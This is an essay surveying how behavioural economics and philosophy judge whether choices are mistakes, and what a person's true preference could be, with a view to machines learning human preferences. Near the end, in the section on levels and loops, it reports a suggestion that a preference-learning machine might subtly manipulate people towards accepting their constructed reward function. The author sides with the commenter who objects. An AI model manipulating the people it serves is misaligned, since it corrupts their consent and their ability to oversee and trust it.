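Choices can also be consistent when they reflect little underlying preference. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) showed 55 MIT business students six products with an average retail price of about $70, without mentioning prices. They asked each student whether they would buy each product for the last two digits of their social security number in dollars, and then asked for the most they would pay. A random device determined which of the two answers would count, and each student could end up buying one product, so either answer could cost them real money.

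Students with social security numbers above the median offered between 57 and 107 per cent more than those below it. The table shows the average offers from the fifth of students with the lowest numbers and the fifth with the highest.

| Product | Lowest numbers | Highest numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Cordless trackball | $8.64 | $26.18 |
| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 |
| Average wine | $8.64 | $27.91 |
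| Rare wine | $11.73 | $37.55 |
| Design book | $12.82 | $30.00 |
| Belgian chocolates | $9.55 | $20.64 |

Each fifth contained only about eleven people, so the exact multiples are uncertain, but the correlation was statistically significant for all six products. The students still ranked related products consistently, with more than 95 per cent valuing the keyboard above the trackball and the better wine above the ordinary one.

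Unfamiliarity with the products might explain this, so the researchers also used something that people could sample. They played 132 people at MIT a high-pitched scream for 30 seconds. They then asked one group whether they would hypothetically listen to it again for 10 cents, asked another group the same question with 50 cents, and gave a third group no figure. Everyone then named the lowest payment they would accept for further screams. The average was about 40 cents in the 10-cent group, 60 cents in the 50-cent group and 44 cents in the group given no figure.

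Ariely and colleagues think that people start with a range of acceptable prices and no exact value within it. Someone whose social security number ends in 25 might have a range of $5 to $30 for the ordinary wine. If she agrees, for whatever reason, to pay $25 for it, she will then be willing to pay more than $25 for the rare wine, because she knows it is better. Anyone who remembers their earlier choices and accepts transitivity can keep choosing this way without violating an axiom. An economist who saw only the later choices would find a well-behaved set of preferences, even though they started from a social security number.

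If this account is right, the student had no exact price in mind for the number to distort. Almost everyone would agree that the number shouldn't have affected her offer, but nobody can say what an error-free offer would have been. *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, by the same researchers, reports three further studies in which some people did not know beforehand whether an experience was good or bad, even after trying a sample of it.

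### Choices that vary with the frame

An observer could instead look for choices that change when only the presentation changes. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes a well-known example from 1990. Students who had just received a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to sell it back. Others, who could choose between a mug and money, valued the mug at $3.12. Both groups would leave with either a mug or some cash, so it seems irrational for the valuations to differ so much, but the difference doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

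Bernheim and Rangel developed a way to give advice without answering that question. They describe a choice situation as a pair (X, d), where X is the set of options and d is the *ancillary condition*. This is a feature that may affect the choice but that an adviser should ignore when judging which option is better, such as the order of the options or a number the person has just heard. C(X, d) is the set of options that the person is willing to choose in that situation, and G is the set of situations from which the adviser takes guidance. Their *unambiguous choice* relation, P\*, is then:

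x P\* y if y ∉ C(X, d) for every (X, d) in G where X contains both x and y

In words, x ranks above y if the person never chooses y when x is available.

A field experiment that Infante and colleagues describe provides a suitable case. Workers chose free snacks for delivery a week later, and were more likely to pick unhealthy ones if they chose in the late afternoon, when most of them were hungrier, than if they chose after lunch. Suppose that one worker makes these choices:

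| Snacks on offer | Choice after lunch | Choice in the late afternoon |
|---|---|---|
| apple, chocolate bar | apple | chocolate bar |
| apple, rice cake | apple | apple |
| chocolate bar, rice cake | chocolate bar | chocolate bar |
| all three | apple | chocolate bar |

She never takes the rice cake when she could have the apple or the chocolate bar, so P\* ranks both above the rice cake. But she sometimes takes the apple over the chocolate bar and sometimes the reverse, so P\* doesn't rank those two. An adviser choosing for her should avoid the rice cake but has no basis for choosing between the other two.

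P\* also handles cyclic choices. Suppose someone chooses a over b, b over c, and c over a, and chooses a when all three are available. Ordinary revealed preference from the pairs gives a cycle with no best option. Under P\*, a ranks above b and b above c, but c doesn't rank above a, because the person chose a from the full set, which included c. Bernheim and Rangel prove that P\* never produces a cycle if G includes every finite set of options.

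They also prove that no other relation can rank more options without overruling something the person chose in G. This makes P\* a cautious guide, but it also means P\* alone never identifies an error. If a student would pay up to $10 for chocolates after seeing a low number and up to $20 after a high one, the adviser can say that she should buy at $8 and refuse at $25, but not whether she should buy at $15. If the shopper with the jams always chooses strawberry when there is one other flavour and nothing when there are thirty, both strawberry and nothing remain candidates for what is best for her.

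The result depends on where the adviser draws the line between X and d. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether a feature would change if somebody else made the decision on the person's behalf. A red car is still red if a friend chooses it, so colour belongs to the option. When the person chooses is a fact about their choosing, so it belongs to d. By this test, the worker's hunger when she eats the snack is part of the option, while her hunger when she orders it belongs to d. Bernheim and Rangel accept that other analysts may draw the line differently.

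To call the late-afternoon choice wrong, the adviser has to remove it from G. Letting the worker decide which of her choices count doesn't solve the problem. Bernheim and Rangel treat such a *meta-choice* as one more choice situation, which the adviser would need a reason to rank above the others. They add that when the conflict is between deciding in advance and deciding in the moment, any meta-choice has to be made in advance, so it can hardly be neutral.

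### Misunderstood options

Bernheim and Rangel do propose one reason for removing a choice from G. A choice is suspect if the person is wrong about what the options are. It is a mistake if it also conflicts with choices the person makes when they understand the options. By this definition, the error is in the person's understanding of the options, and the choice may have been good given that understanding.

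An adviser can use evidence other than choices to find such misunderstandings. Suppose a man chooses x when someone describes the options aloud, and y when part of the description is in writing. If the room was dark, or an eye doctor certifies that he is blind, most people would rely on his choice of x. A short quiz about the options can also reveal misunderstandings.

This works well for the curry, the back of the menu and the traffic. It may also cover the household with the tariffs, since Bernheim and Rangel accept complexity as a reason to suspect a choice. It applies to the Ana who expects every workout to be worse than it is, because Bernheim and Rangel count a wrong forecast of consequences as a misunderstanding. It doesn't obviously apply to the weak-willed Ana, who knows exactly what she is giving up. It doesn't obviously apply to the student either, although she is the clearest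 case of bias in the table, because she can see the chocolates and knows that her social security number has nothing to do with them.

The adviser also has to assume which facts are relevant, because nobody knows everything about what they choose. A shopper who is wrong about where the cocoa came from has misunderstood the chocolate only if she cares about its origin. Evidence from the brain requires a similar assumption, because saying that a brain system malfunctions assumes something about what the system is for. Bernheim and Rangel argue that an addictive drug makes the brain's system for forecasting rewards malfunction when the addict sees cues associated with the drug, so an adviser should disregard choices made near those cues.

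### Mistakes inferred from bets

Behaviour can reveal a misunderstanding if the observer finds a setting where it is obvious what the person wants. *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* (Kőszegi and Rabin, 2007) illustrates this with an imaginary woman who bets on a fair coin.

| Flips she has just seen | Bet she takes | Bet she turns down |
|---|---|---|
| none | $120 on heads, $90 on tails | $85 on heads, $120 on tails |
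| none | $90 on heads, $120 on tails | $120 on heads, $85 on tails |
| three heads | $85 on heads, $120 on tails | $120 on heads, $90 on tails |
| three tails | $120 on heads, $85 on tails | $90 on heads, $120 on tails |

After three heads, she takes a bet that pays $120 or $85 and turns down one that pays $120 or $90. With a fair coin, anyone who likes money should do the opposite, whatever they think of risk. Her choice makes sense if she believes that tails is due. If she goes by the average payout, and q is the probability she gives to tails, then

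85(1 − q) + 120q > 120(1 − q) + 90q

so q must be above 35/65, or about 54 per cent. Her choices after three tails show the same mistake in reverse, and when she has seen no flips she doesn't make it. This pattern is the *gambler's fallacy*.

An observer who knows about her mistake can use it to learn which fruit she prefers. Suppose that after three heads she chooses a gamble that gives four apples on heads and four oranges on tails over one that gives five oranges on heads and five apples on tails. An observer who assumed her beliefs were accurate would conclude that she wants less fruit, even though she chooses the five-fruit gamble when she has seen no flips. An observer who knows that she expects tails would see that she gave up a piece of fruit to get oranges on the side she thinks more likely, and would infer that she prefers oranges to apples.

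Bets can also distinguish slips from false beliefs. If asked to bet on which direction the next car would come from, the American would bet correctly, so his error was a slip. The woman with the curry would have bet that it was mild, so her error was a false belief. The student would presumably bet that her social security number doesn't affect the quality of the chocolates, so a false belief about that can't explain her offer.

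This argument assumes that the value of money to the woman has nothing to do with the coin. *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (2008) calls this assumption "painfully reasonable" but acknowledges that she might instead enjoy betting on a change. Kőszegi and Rabin prefer the gambler's fallacy as an explanation because it predicts her behaviour in other settings, whereas the enjoyment explanation needs a new assumption each time. They don't claim that choices can rule the enjoyment out. Their reasoning reaches the same conclusion as Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, that any behaviour, combined with any claim about what is good for the person, is consistent with full rationality. In Kőszegi and Rabin's most extreme example, a woman chooses cake over a painful early death whenever she can, yet would be happiest if death were her only option. No choice she makes could refute this,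 because her choices from a set of options don't show how she would feel about not having those options.

Real data are more open to dispute than the coin example. Kőszegi and Rabin cite a 2002 experiment in which heroin addicts could pay to receive a dose of a substitute drug at a set time in the future. Those who had recently taken drugs offered significantly less than those who were craving them, though all were experienced addicts buying for the same future situation. Kőszegi and Rabin conclude that people underestimate cravings they don't currently feel. But people who are craving might also overestimate how much they will want the drug later, and the two averages alone can't show which group predicted more accurately.

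Racetrack bets are similarly ambiguous. People bet too much on outsiders and too little on favourites, which may be because they enjoy risk or because they misjudge the odds. Snowberg and Wolfers fitted both explanations to bets on the winner, then checked which could also account for compound bets, such as naming the first two horses in order. The evidence favoured misjudged odds. This test is more informative than looking at one kind of bet, but it works only if people's taste for risk is the same in every kind of bet at the track.

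### The best use of limited thinking

So far the standard has been a person who makes no mistakes at all. Nobody has unlimited time or attention, so some psychologists, among them Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths, compare people with the best that a limited mind could do. Under *resource rationality*, a person thinks well if they use the procedure h that gives the highest value of

E[value of the resulting choice] − cost of h

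Whether a quick choice is an error depends on whether more thought would have been worth the time and mental effort. Suppose a household needs three hours to compare a dozen tariffs, and it values that time and effort at $60. If a full comparison would save $40, the household is right to pick a tariff quickly, even though the one it picks is not the cheapest. If the comparison would save $300, a household that picks quickly has thought too little. By this standard, a choice can turn out badly without any error in how the person decided.

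In Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues' explanation of anchoring, a person starts from the number they have just heard, adjusts it step by step towards their own valuation, and stops when another step isn't worth the effort. Suppose the chocolates are worth $12 to the student, an offer e dollars away from this costs her e²/20 dollars on average, and each dollar of adjustment takes 20 cents' worth of effort. Another step is worthwhile as long as e/10 is greater than 0.2, so she stops $2 short, offering $14 after hearing 20 and $10 after hearing 4. The number still affects her offer, but no better procedure was available to her.

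For the keyboard, the averages of the top and bottom fifths were about $40 apart. In this model, each group would have stopped roughly $20 short, so a dollar of adjustment took $2 of effort. That seems a lot for a few seconds' thought. However, a researcher can change the formula for the loss, or suppose the students were very unsure what a keyboard was worth to them.

That freedom is the main weakness of the criterion. If a researcher can see the behaviour and then decide how heavily to weigh the effort of thinking, almost any behaviour can be the best use of limited thought. The researcher also must know what the person is trying to achieve and, in the case of anchoring, must assume that the person doesn't value being close to the number for its own sake. Finally, the researcher must choose the period over which to judge a habit. Looking left before crossing is an excellent use of attention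 in Boston, but whether the American's habit is a mistake depends on whether that period is his whole life or his week in London.

### Counting the people who overlooked something

Some recent work asks how much an analyst can learn about limited attention when individual choices are hidden. Kops, Manzini and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Behavioral Types*, consider an analyst who sees only the share of people choosing each product. The population contains several types of chooser, and the analyst wants to know how common each type is. In their notation,

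p = Mπ

Here p lists the products' shares, π lists the types' shares, and each column of M gives one type's probability of choosing each product. The analyst knows in advance which entries of M are zero. For example, vegans never choose meat.

The main theorem is that, apart from exceptional values of the probabilities, the analyst can recover π exactly when they can pair each type with a different product that the type might choose. For example, if two types can only choose the same single product, the analyst can't tell from its share how many people belong to each type.

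In one example about attention, everyone ranks product x above y and y above z, but some people notice only one product, some two and some all three. Those who notice all three always choose x, so the analyst pairs them with x. Those who notice two never choose z, so the analyst pairs them with y, and pairs those who notice only one with z.

Suppose also that people who notice only one product are equally likely to notice any of the three, and that people who notice two are equally likely to notice any pair. Products x, y and z have shares of 70, 20 and 10 per cent. Only people who notice one product choose z, and a third of them do, so they make up 30 per cent of the population. They also account for 10 points of y's share. The other 10 points come from people who notice two products and miss x. These are a third of the people who notice two products, so that group is also 30 per cent of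 the population. The remaining 40 per cent notice all three products.

On this account, 30 per cent of people missed the product they would have liked best. But the same shares would arise if everyone noticed every product and 30 per cent preferred y or z. The analyst can rule that out only because everyone in the model ranks x first. Kops and colleagues make no claim about which choices are mistakes. Their theorem shows when an analyst can tell apart types that somebody has already described, and each description has to include the type's preferences.

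### Three prices for chocolate

Armstrong compares three situations to show what such descriptions must contain. In each, one detail changes and people pay a different price for chocolate.

| What differs | What happens | Is it a bias? |
|---|---|---|
| A number the buyer has just considered | Higher number, higher price | Almost everyone says yes |
| The seller's attitude | Rude seller, lower price | People disagree |
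| The taste of the chocolate | Delicious chocolate, higher price | Almost everyone says no |

The prices follow the same pattern in all three cases, so an observer who looked only at the prices would have to call all three biases or all three preferences. The verdicts in the last column are Armstrong's predictions rather than survey results, but they are easy to believe. Nobody seriously suggests, for example, that people value naming prices close to numbers they have just heard.

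The criteria for error don't reproduce these verdicts on their own. Buyers break no axiom if the chocolate counts as a different product whenever the detail changes, and they break one in all three situations if it doesn't. They may also fully understand what they are buying each time. A resource-rational buyer could ignore the seller's manners with little thought, but people disagree about whether the buyer ought to.

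Bernheim and Rangel's test for separating options from ancillary conditions works better. If a friend does the shopping, the taste still comes with the chocolate but the number doesn't, so the taste is part of the option and the number is a condition of choosing. The test is ambiguous for the rude seller. The friend now has the unpleasant conversation, so the rudeness seems to be a condition of choosing. But the buyer may also object to giving a rude man money, and that objection is just as strong if the friend pays. Whether rudeness is an irrelevant detail therefore depends on what the buyer cares about, which is what the observer was hoping to infer from the price.

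### The rational agent inside

All this assumes that there is a correct choice behind the varying ones. Infante and colleagues doubt this, and criticise *preference purification*, a common approach among economists who study irrational behaviour. Economists who use it treat choices that vary with irrelevant context as mistakes. They then try to reconstruct the preferences that the person would have acted on with full attention, information, cognitive ability and self-control, and assume that these preferences don't vary with context. Infante and colleagues argue that this treats a human being as a rational agent trapped inside an error-prone psychological shell. They know that economists don't literally believe in such an agent, but say that the method works only if people have the capacities the agent would have.

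They make three criticisms, which they restate in *'On the Econ within'* (2016), a reply to the philosopher Daniel Hausman:

- Psychologists can explain why people choose whatever is displayed most prominently by explaining how the display directs attention. Calling one distribution of attention "correct" adds nothing to the explanation.
- Economists who define error as a departure from correct reasoning don't say what correct reasoning is, or how it would produce stable preferences.
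- Correct reasoning may not lead to a single ranking. If it doesn't, someone who chooses differently in different contexts need not have made an error, even when the context has nothing to do with their interests.

In one example, Joe buys cake in a cafeteria that displays it prominently. Hausman argued that an observer can attribute a preference for fruit to Joe without imagining a rational agent inside him. Joe cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges, so his health and appearance evidently matter more to him than sweets.

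Infante and colleagues respond by describing Joe more fully. He cares about his health, but he also thinks that small pleasures matter and that people can be too strict about their resolutions. In the cafeteria he weighs these things and chooses the cake. In front of the mirror, full and looking at his waistline, he weighs them again and regrets the cake. But if he had brought too little money and had to settle for fruit, he might have regretted that at the time. An observer who says that Joe is right at the mirror needs a reason to prefer the judgment he makes there. Asking Joe which context reflects his true self doesn't provide one, because his answer may depend on where he is asked.

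Hausman also suggested running experiments that present the options without bias. Infante and colleagues answer that nobody knows which presentation is unbiased. For some pairs of options, people choose one when asked to pick but put a higher price on the other when asked to value each separately, and neither question is obviously biased.

*The econ within or the econ above* gives a different reply. It distinguishes *procedural rationality*, which concerns how a person reasons, from *structural rationality*, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. It argues that an economist can explain purified preferences in structural terms, without an inner reasoner. This answers the complaint that purification relies on a fictional psychology, since two attitudes can conflict whether or not anything inside the person can resolve the conflict. It is less clear that it answers the point about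 multiple rankings, because Joe could make his attitudes coherent either by giving up cake or by giving up his regret.

The objection doesn't apply equally to every error. Infante and colleagues accept that a household that pays more than it needs to for identical electricity has probably made a mistake, because an observer can rank the tariffs by price without consulting the household's own judgements. The pedestrian and the woman with the curry are similar, because each has an aim that stays the same across contexts and fails to achieve it.

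Joe's aims also stay the same, but how much each one matters to him changes with the context, as does the student's price for chocolates. Ana may be like Joe, giving more weight to her fitness on Sunday and to her rest on Thursday evening, without having false beliefs or breaking any rule of reasoning on either day. If so, neither day's preference is a mistake.

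## What a person's true preference could be

If neither of Ana's preferences is a mistake, a machine can't choose between them by looking for errors. It needs an account of which preference is the *true* one, meaning the one it should attribute to her and act on. Ana's true preference could be the one she endorses, or the one she would have if she knew more and reasoned well. She may also have no complete preference until somebody asks, in which case the machine has to construct some of it.

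### The preference Ana endorses

Armstrong's proposal in *Learning (meta-)preferences*, which corrects revealed preferences only for influences that the person disowns at some level, is an endorsement account. We can write it as

R = R_r − B

Here R_r is the revealed reward function and B is the contribution of bias.

The Ana who halves the value of whatever comes later acts as if training were worth 2 units less than the sofa. Without the halving, training would be worth 1 unit more than the sofa, so the halving contributes −3. If she disowns the halving, then B = −3 and R = −2 − (−3) = +1, and the machine should help her get to the gym. If she thinks people ought to live for the present, then B = 0 and R = −2, and the machine should leave her alone. The main attraction of this account is that two people with the same habits can have different true preferences, and nobody else's idea of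 rationality determines what those preferences are.

Armstrong saw a difficulty when preferences at different levels conflict. A desire to stop procrastinating is good, but not if acting on it makes someone much less imaginative. He would have liked to weigh the two against each other but didn't know how, so he gave higher-order preferences precedence over all lower ones. A third-order preference for imagination could then override part of the second-order preference against procrastination. The drawback is that even a passing higher-order wish overrides a passionate lower-order one.

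In 2019 Armstrong revised the model so that each preference has a weight reflecting how intensely the person holds it, and a meta-preference raises or lowers the weights of the preferences below it. A vague desire to live up to some formal standard need not overrule a strong love for a particular person, or empathy for an enemy.

For example, Ana's preference for rest might have a weight of 0.6 and her preference for exercise a weight of 0.4. Her wish to be keener on exercise moves some weight from rest to exercise, and the machine then serves whichever preference has more weight.

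| Ana's wish to be keener | Rest | Exercise | 2019 model | 2016 model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| absent | 0.60 | 0.40 | sofa | sofa |
| strong, moves 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.70 | gym | gym |
| faint, moves 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.45 | sofa | gym |

Any wish that moves more than 0.1 reverses the choice. The faint wish changes nothing in the revised model, but it determines the choice in the original because it comes from a higher level.

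Weights also suit feelings that people only partly reject. Armstrong's example is the fear people feel on amusement park rides, which are extremely safe. People don't want that fear to cripple them, but they would find the ride bland without it. Because the machine adds the weighted preferences together, it can also find compromises. Armstrong suggests, for example, that an altruist with murderous tendencies could combine charity work with aggressive online gaming.

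In the original model, the machine had to learn only what Ana disowns, but in the revision it must also learn how strongly she disowns it. Behaviour doesn't determine these weights, so Armstrong hoped to infer them from the mental models people use when they compare options.

### Why a higher level should count

Neither model explains why Ana's opinion of a desire should have authority over the desire. Watson raised the same objection to Frankfurt's second-order volitions in *Free Agency* (1975).

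The philosopher Richard Holton illustrates the objection with two examples in notes for a metaphysics course. In one, borrowed from Jeanette Kennett, someone wants to want strawberries because it would be socially useful. It is hard to see why such a trivial wish should represent the whole person. In the other, a second-order desire is implanted by hypnosis. If a hypnotist made Ana want to love the gym, an endorsement account would imply that her true preference had changed. Requiring her to endorse the new wish at a third level wouldn't help, because the hypnotist could implant that endorsement too.

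Watson instead distinguishes what a person desires from what they *value*. In his account, a person's values are the principles and ends that they would say, when calm and not deceiving themselves, make up a good, fulfilling and defensible life. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet, yet see no value in the injury. Watson also compares two men who abstain from sex. One thinks that sex has some value but celibacy has more, so he gives something up. The other thinks his desires are the work of the devil and believes he loses nothing. A machine would observe the same abstinence in both men, but it should give weight only to the first man's desire.

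Strong moral feelings don't always express values in this sense. Someone brought up to believe that divorce is wicked may feel guilty at the thought of it while seeing no reason to stay married. Ana's approval of exercise could also be left over from her upbringing. Watson's test is whether she would defend it when she is calm. That is a better question for a friend to ask than whether she feels guilty about staying on the sofa.

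But the friend has to recognise a calm moment. Watson accepts that a desire can make a person think its object worthwhile only while the desire lasts, and he suggests checking what they think before and after. For Ana, that would mean trusting Sunday and Friday over Thursday evening. This works for a sudden craving, but Ana's tiredness comes back every evening, and it isn't obvious that her rested judgements are the ones to trust. Watson also admits that valuing is hard to distinguish from desiring in behavioural terms, so his account gives the learner a better target but doesn't make that target easier to observe.

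### Levels and loops

Weights help with the regress of levels. When higher levels always override lower ones, Ana's evening depends on where the machine stops asking, since each new judgement may reverse the last. Suppose instead that her wish to be keener moves 0.3 to exercise, and that each further level undoes half of the previous level's change. The weight on exercise goes from 0.4 to 0.7, then to 0.55, 0.625 and 0.5875, and it settles at 0.6. Exercise stays ahead of rest from the second level upwards, so the machine can stop at any of those levels and reach the same choice.

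The weight settles only if higher levels have less effect. If each level fully reversed the change made by the level below, the weight would alternate between 0.7 and 0.4 forever. People hold few strong views three or four levels up, so for most of them the effects plausibly shrink. A philosopher who cares more about method than about how to spend an evening could be an exception.

Some meta-preferences refer to themselves, which causes a different problem. Armstrong gives the example "all simple meta-preferences should be penalised", which is itself a simple meta-preference. Suppose it starts with a weight of 0.5 and multiplies the starting weight of every simple meta-preference by 1 minus its own current weight. Its weight first falls to 0.25. The penalty is then smaller, so its weight rises to 0.375, and it eventually settles at a third. The opposite rule, that simple meta-preferences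 should count for more, goes from 0.5 to 0.75 to 0.875 and approaches 1, doubling its weight with no support except from itself.

Armstrong prevents such loops by ordering meta-preferences and letting each one refer only to those below it. This excludes meta-preferences that refer to themselves, which he listed as an open problem. He thought the formal paradoxes were probably solvable and worried more about people's common tendency to reject values because somebody else imposed them. If a machine tells Ana, "You really prefer the gym," she may disagree because a machine said it.

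He suggested involving people in constructing their own reward function, and added that once the machine's designers were confident the result was safe, they might want the machine to manipulate people subtly towards accepting it. A commenter asked why people shouldn't be free to change the result, and warned that anyone who discovered the manipulation would trust the machine less. The commenter's position is stronger, because if the machine has manipulated Ana into agreeing, her agreement is no better evidence of what she endorses than the hypnotist's implant.

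### Huckleberry Finn

An endorsed preference can also be much worse than the one it overrules. *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (Bennett, 1974) discusses an episode from Mark Twain's novel in which Huck is helping his friend Jim escape from slavery. The only principles Huck knows are those of rural Missouri, where owning a person is like owning anything else, so he believes he is robbing Jim's owner. He sets off in a canoe to turn Jim in. When two men hunting for runaways ask whether the man on his raft is black or white, Huck can't bring himself to give Jim up. He says the man is white, and concludes that he himself is weak.

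Bennett observes that all of Huck's reasons are on the side of his conscience. He has arguments for giving Jim up and only a sick feeling against it. In the 2016 model, his sympathy for Jim is therefore a bias, and a machine that subtracted it would turn Jim in on Huck's behalf. Watson's account gives the same answer, at least if Huck's principles are what he would defend in a cool moment. With weights, the result could go either way, because Huck's sympathy and conscience are both strong.

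Trusting feelings over principles would be no better as a general rule. Bennett describes a mother who is right to overcome her urge to hold on to her sick, screaming child instead of handing him to a doctor. He also discusses Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, who felt some sympathy for his victims and was proud of acting against it.

An endorsement theorist can reply that a person's true preference need not be a good one. When Bennett calls a morality bad, he means that he deeply disapproves of it, and Huck doesn't share his disapproval. Armstrong accepted in 2019 that the reward function representing a bigoted or selfish person will be bigoted or selfish too. But when a commenter objected that many people have terrible meta-preferences, he answered that he would give those people's preferences more weight. That would save Jim, but someone other than Huck would have to judge that Huck's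 meta-preferences are terrible, and the account was meant to work without such a judge.

Some philosophers think that Huck doesn't disown his sympathy completely, because he already half recognises his loyalty to Jim as a moral motive. Twain himself described the chapter as a collision between a sound heart and a deformed conscience. If these philosophers are right, Huck has two competing moral motives, and the machine would still need a reason to follow one over the other.

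### Asking people what they endorse

Even if endorsement has authority, people may report it poorly. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence from survey research that the wording and order of questions systematically affect people's answers. Suppose a machine asks Ana how fit she hopes to be at seventy, and then whether she wishes she were keener on exercise. She will probably say yes. If it had first asked whether she is too hard on herself, she might have said that she would rather enjoy her evenings. Armstrong's remedy was to use only short questions that stay close to the person's ordinary life. This limits how far a questioner can lead Ana, but the order of the questions can still affect her answers.

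People also tend to notice biases more readily in others than in themselves, which psychologists call the *bias blind spot*. A machine that subtracts only what people disown will therefore subtract too little. It could ask Ana's sister about Ana's biases, but B would then include things Ana has never disowned.

*Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, a reply to the 2019 proposal, is more pessimistic about higher levels. It argues that people often say things about how to reason that would be disastrous if a machine carried them out, and that each extra step of such reasoning makes an untrustworthy machine even less trustworthy. This seems right about sweeping principles, because someone who says that all their values should follow from one simple rule has probably not imagined many of the results. The objection is weaker against modest judgements such as Ana's, which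 she can compare with what she knows of her own evenings.

The endorsement account is also circular. Suppose Ana says, "I want to be free of bias." She has disowned every bias, so B should contain all of them. To fill in B, the machine must identify the biases, but the account defines a bias as whatever belongs in B. A list containing only the sofa's evening pull would therefore satisfy her request, as would one containing only her athletic sister's influence, or an empty list.

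In 2019 Armstrong noticed that a wish to be free of bias contains some model of what bias is, and proposed using that model to sort a person's preferences. The machine can do this only if it gets the concept of bias from somewhere other than the definition, such as the way people ordinarily use the word. Alternatively, Ana could accept or reject the influences on her one at a time. This avoids the circular definition, but she can't reject an influence she doesn't know about.

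### What Ana would want if she knew more

The economist John Harsanyi defended an account based on ideal conditions in an essay in *Utilitarianism and beyond* (Sen and Williams, 1982). He distinguished the preferences people show in their behaviour from their true preferences, which are those they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in a suitable state of mind. On this account, Ana's true preferences would not depend on what she happens to have noticed.

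The philosopher Richard Brandt asked which desires would survive if a person repeatedly and vividly called the relevant facts to mind, a process he named cognitive psychotherapy. Peter Railton, also a philosopher, instead asked what a fully informed version of the person would want the actual person to want. In his example, a traveller doesn't realise he is dehydrated and craves milk, which would make him feel worse. An informed version of him would want him to want clear fluids.

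These accounts work well in the case where Ana misjudges how she will feel. She would prefer the gym if her expectations were accurate, whether or not she has any opinion about her own biases. Armstrong's 2019 model makes the same kind of correction. If someone wants to date a particular person only because they mistakenly think it would make them happy and respected, the machine should preserve their wish for happiness and respect but steer them away from the date.

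However, the three versions can disagree. Suppose Ana hates gyms because her classmates laughed at her in school sports lessons.

| Version | What the ideal conditions might do | Advice for Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Harsanyi | She knows where her dislike comes from, thinks carefully and still has it | Stay at home |
| Brandt | She dwells on the fact that nobody at the gym laughs at her, and the dislike fades | Go to the gym |
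| Railton | Her informed self knows that the actual Ana's dislike will last for years | Take up walking |

Each result is reasonable, though not the only one possible, and Ana's behaviour doesn't favour any of the three idealisations. Under Brandt's idealisation, the result may also depend on how she learns the facts. An hour of vivid film about knee injuries could put her off exercise even if she already knew the statistics.

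It is just as unclear whose standard of reasoning to use. The weak-willed Ana knows all the facts. Training is worth −5 tonight and 6 later, so if later benefits count for a fraction k of their value, training is worth −5 + 6k overall, which is positive only when k is greater than five-sixths. She truly prefers the gym if good reasoning requires her to count her future as fully as her present, but the sofa if it permits her to discount the future by a fifth. More information won't settle this, because the disagreement is about how much the future should matter to her. Savage and Allais likewise both understood the lotteries perfectly but disagreed about which choices were rational.

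In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues suggest a standard that a learner could use in practice. The learner would model people as resource-rational, meaning that they make the best use of limited thinking. It would then allow for mistakes and treat decisions made after longer deliberation as better evidence. In their view, this links preferences to what people would do if they were more thoughtful, reflective and informed, and it may avoid the problem Armstrong and Mindermann found with simplicity.

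Adding an assumption is a sensible way to avoid the problem, but the assumption isn't always safe, as the poor forecasts of DellaVigna and Malmendier's gym members show. Long deliberation is better evidence when people have the facts and only need to work out what follows from them.

Armstrong was wary of taking idealisation too far, because he thought that people who reflected for a very long time might end up with values that owed more to accident than to where they started. He therefore gave little weight to judgements people would make in circumstances far from ordinary life. A commenter asked about someone whose considered wish is to find out their values by doing philosophy. To respect that wish, a machine would have to do philosophy well, so relying on what people endorse still leaves the question of what good reasoning is. Armstrong expected his method to produce something that this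 person could accept as adequate but would find rather ad hoc.

### No complete preference before the question

Endorsement and idealisation both assume that there is a preference to uncover. The MIT students whose offers followed their social security numbers are one reason to doubt this, and Kanwal and Tran describe others. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people favoured a medical treatment more when told how many patients would survive than when told how many would die, although the probabilities were identical. Choosing can also change what people want, and they often come to value the chosen option more and the rejected one less. This effect is most common when the original preference was weak or uncertain, so a machine that makes Ana choose in order to learn her preference may help create it.

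Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain why preferences might be like this. A preference is only a ranking of one option above another, and people arrive at it from reasons and values, such as health, beauty or honesty. These concepts carry far more information than the resulting ranking. Given only the fact that Ana preferred the gym to the sofa on Sunday, a machine can't tell whether she would like dancing, but it can make a reasonable guess if it also has the information that she was thinking about her health.

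Some values may have no common scale. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine someone who must choose between staying in a democratic country, at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a rich one with no political freedom. This person may neither prefer one option nor find them equally good, which is called a *preferential gap*. The usual way to tell a gap from a tie is to improve one option slightly. An extra $10 a month in one country would break a tie, but someone with a preferential gap would still not prefer either option.

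Their model of a decision has three stages, called evaluate, commensurate and decide. Suppose that Ana gives each way of spending the evening a score for exercise and a score for rest:

| | Exercise | Rest |
|---|---|---|
| Gym | 3 | 1 |
| Sofa | 1 | 3 |

After this evaluation, Ana has to commensurate the scores by putting them on one scale. With weights of 0.4 for exercise and 0.6 for rest, the gym comes to 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.8 and the sofa to 2.2, so she decides to stay in. If the weights are swapped, so are the totals, and she goes out. Under the endorsement account, she must already have some weights for her meta-preferences to adjust. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues allow the weights to depend on the context and to be missing in some contexts. Ana may use one set on Sunday and another on Thursday, and have none for a question she has never considered, such as whether to move to a town with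 better gyms and fewer friends.

One participant in the discussion of Armstrong's 2019 proposal argued that people are clusters of atoms and have preferences only under some simplified description of them, so a person's reward function exists in the machine's model and not in the person. Once the designers have chosen a model and a learning procedure, he said, the machine has no further "actual preferences" to check its answer against. He thought the task was to model people as they want to be modelled. He admitted that it would be awkward to begin every explanation by saying that humans don't have actual preferences. Armstrong preferred to say that people have no *consistent* preferences, and that the machine should look for a good approximation that covers the contradictions.

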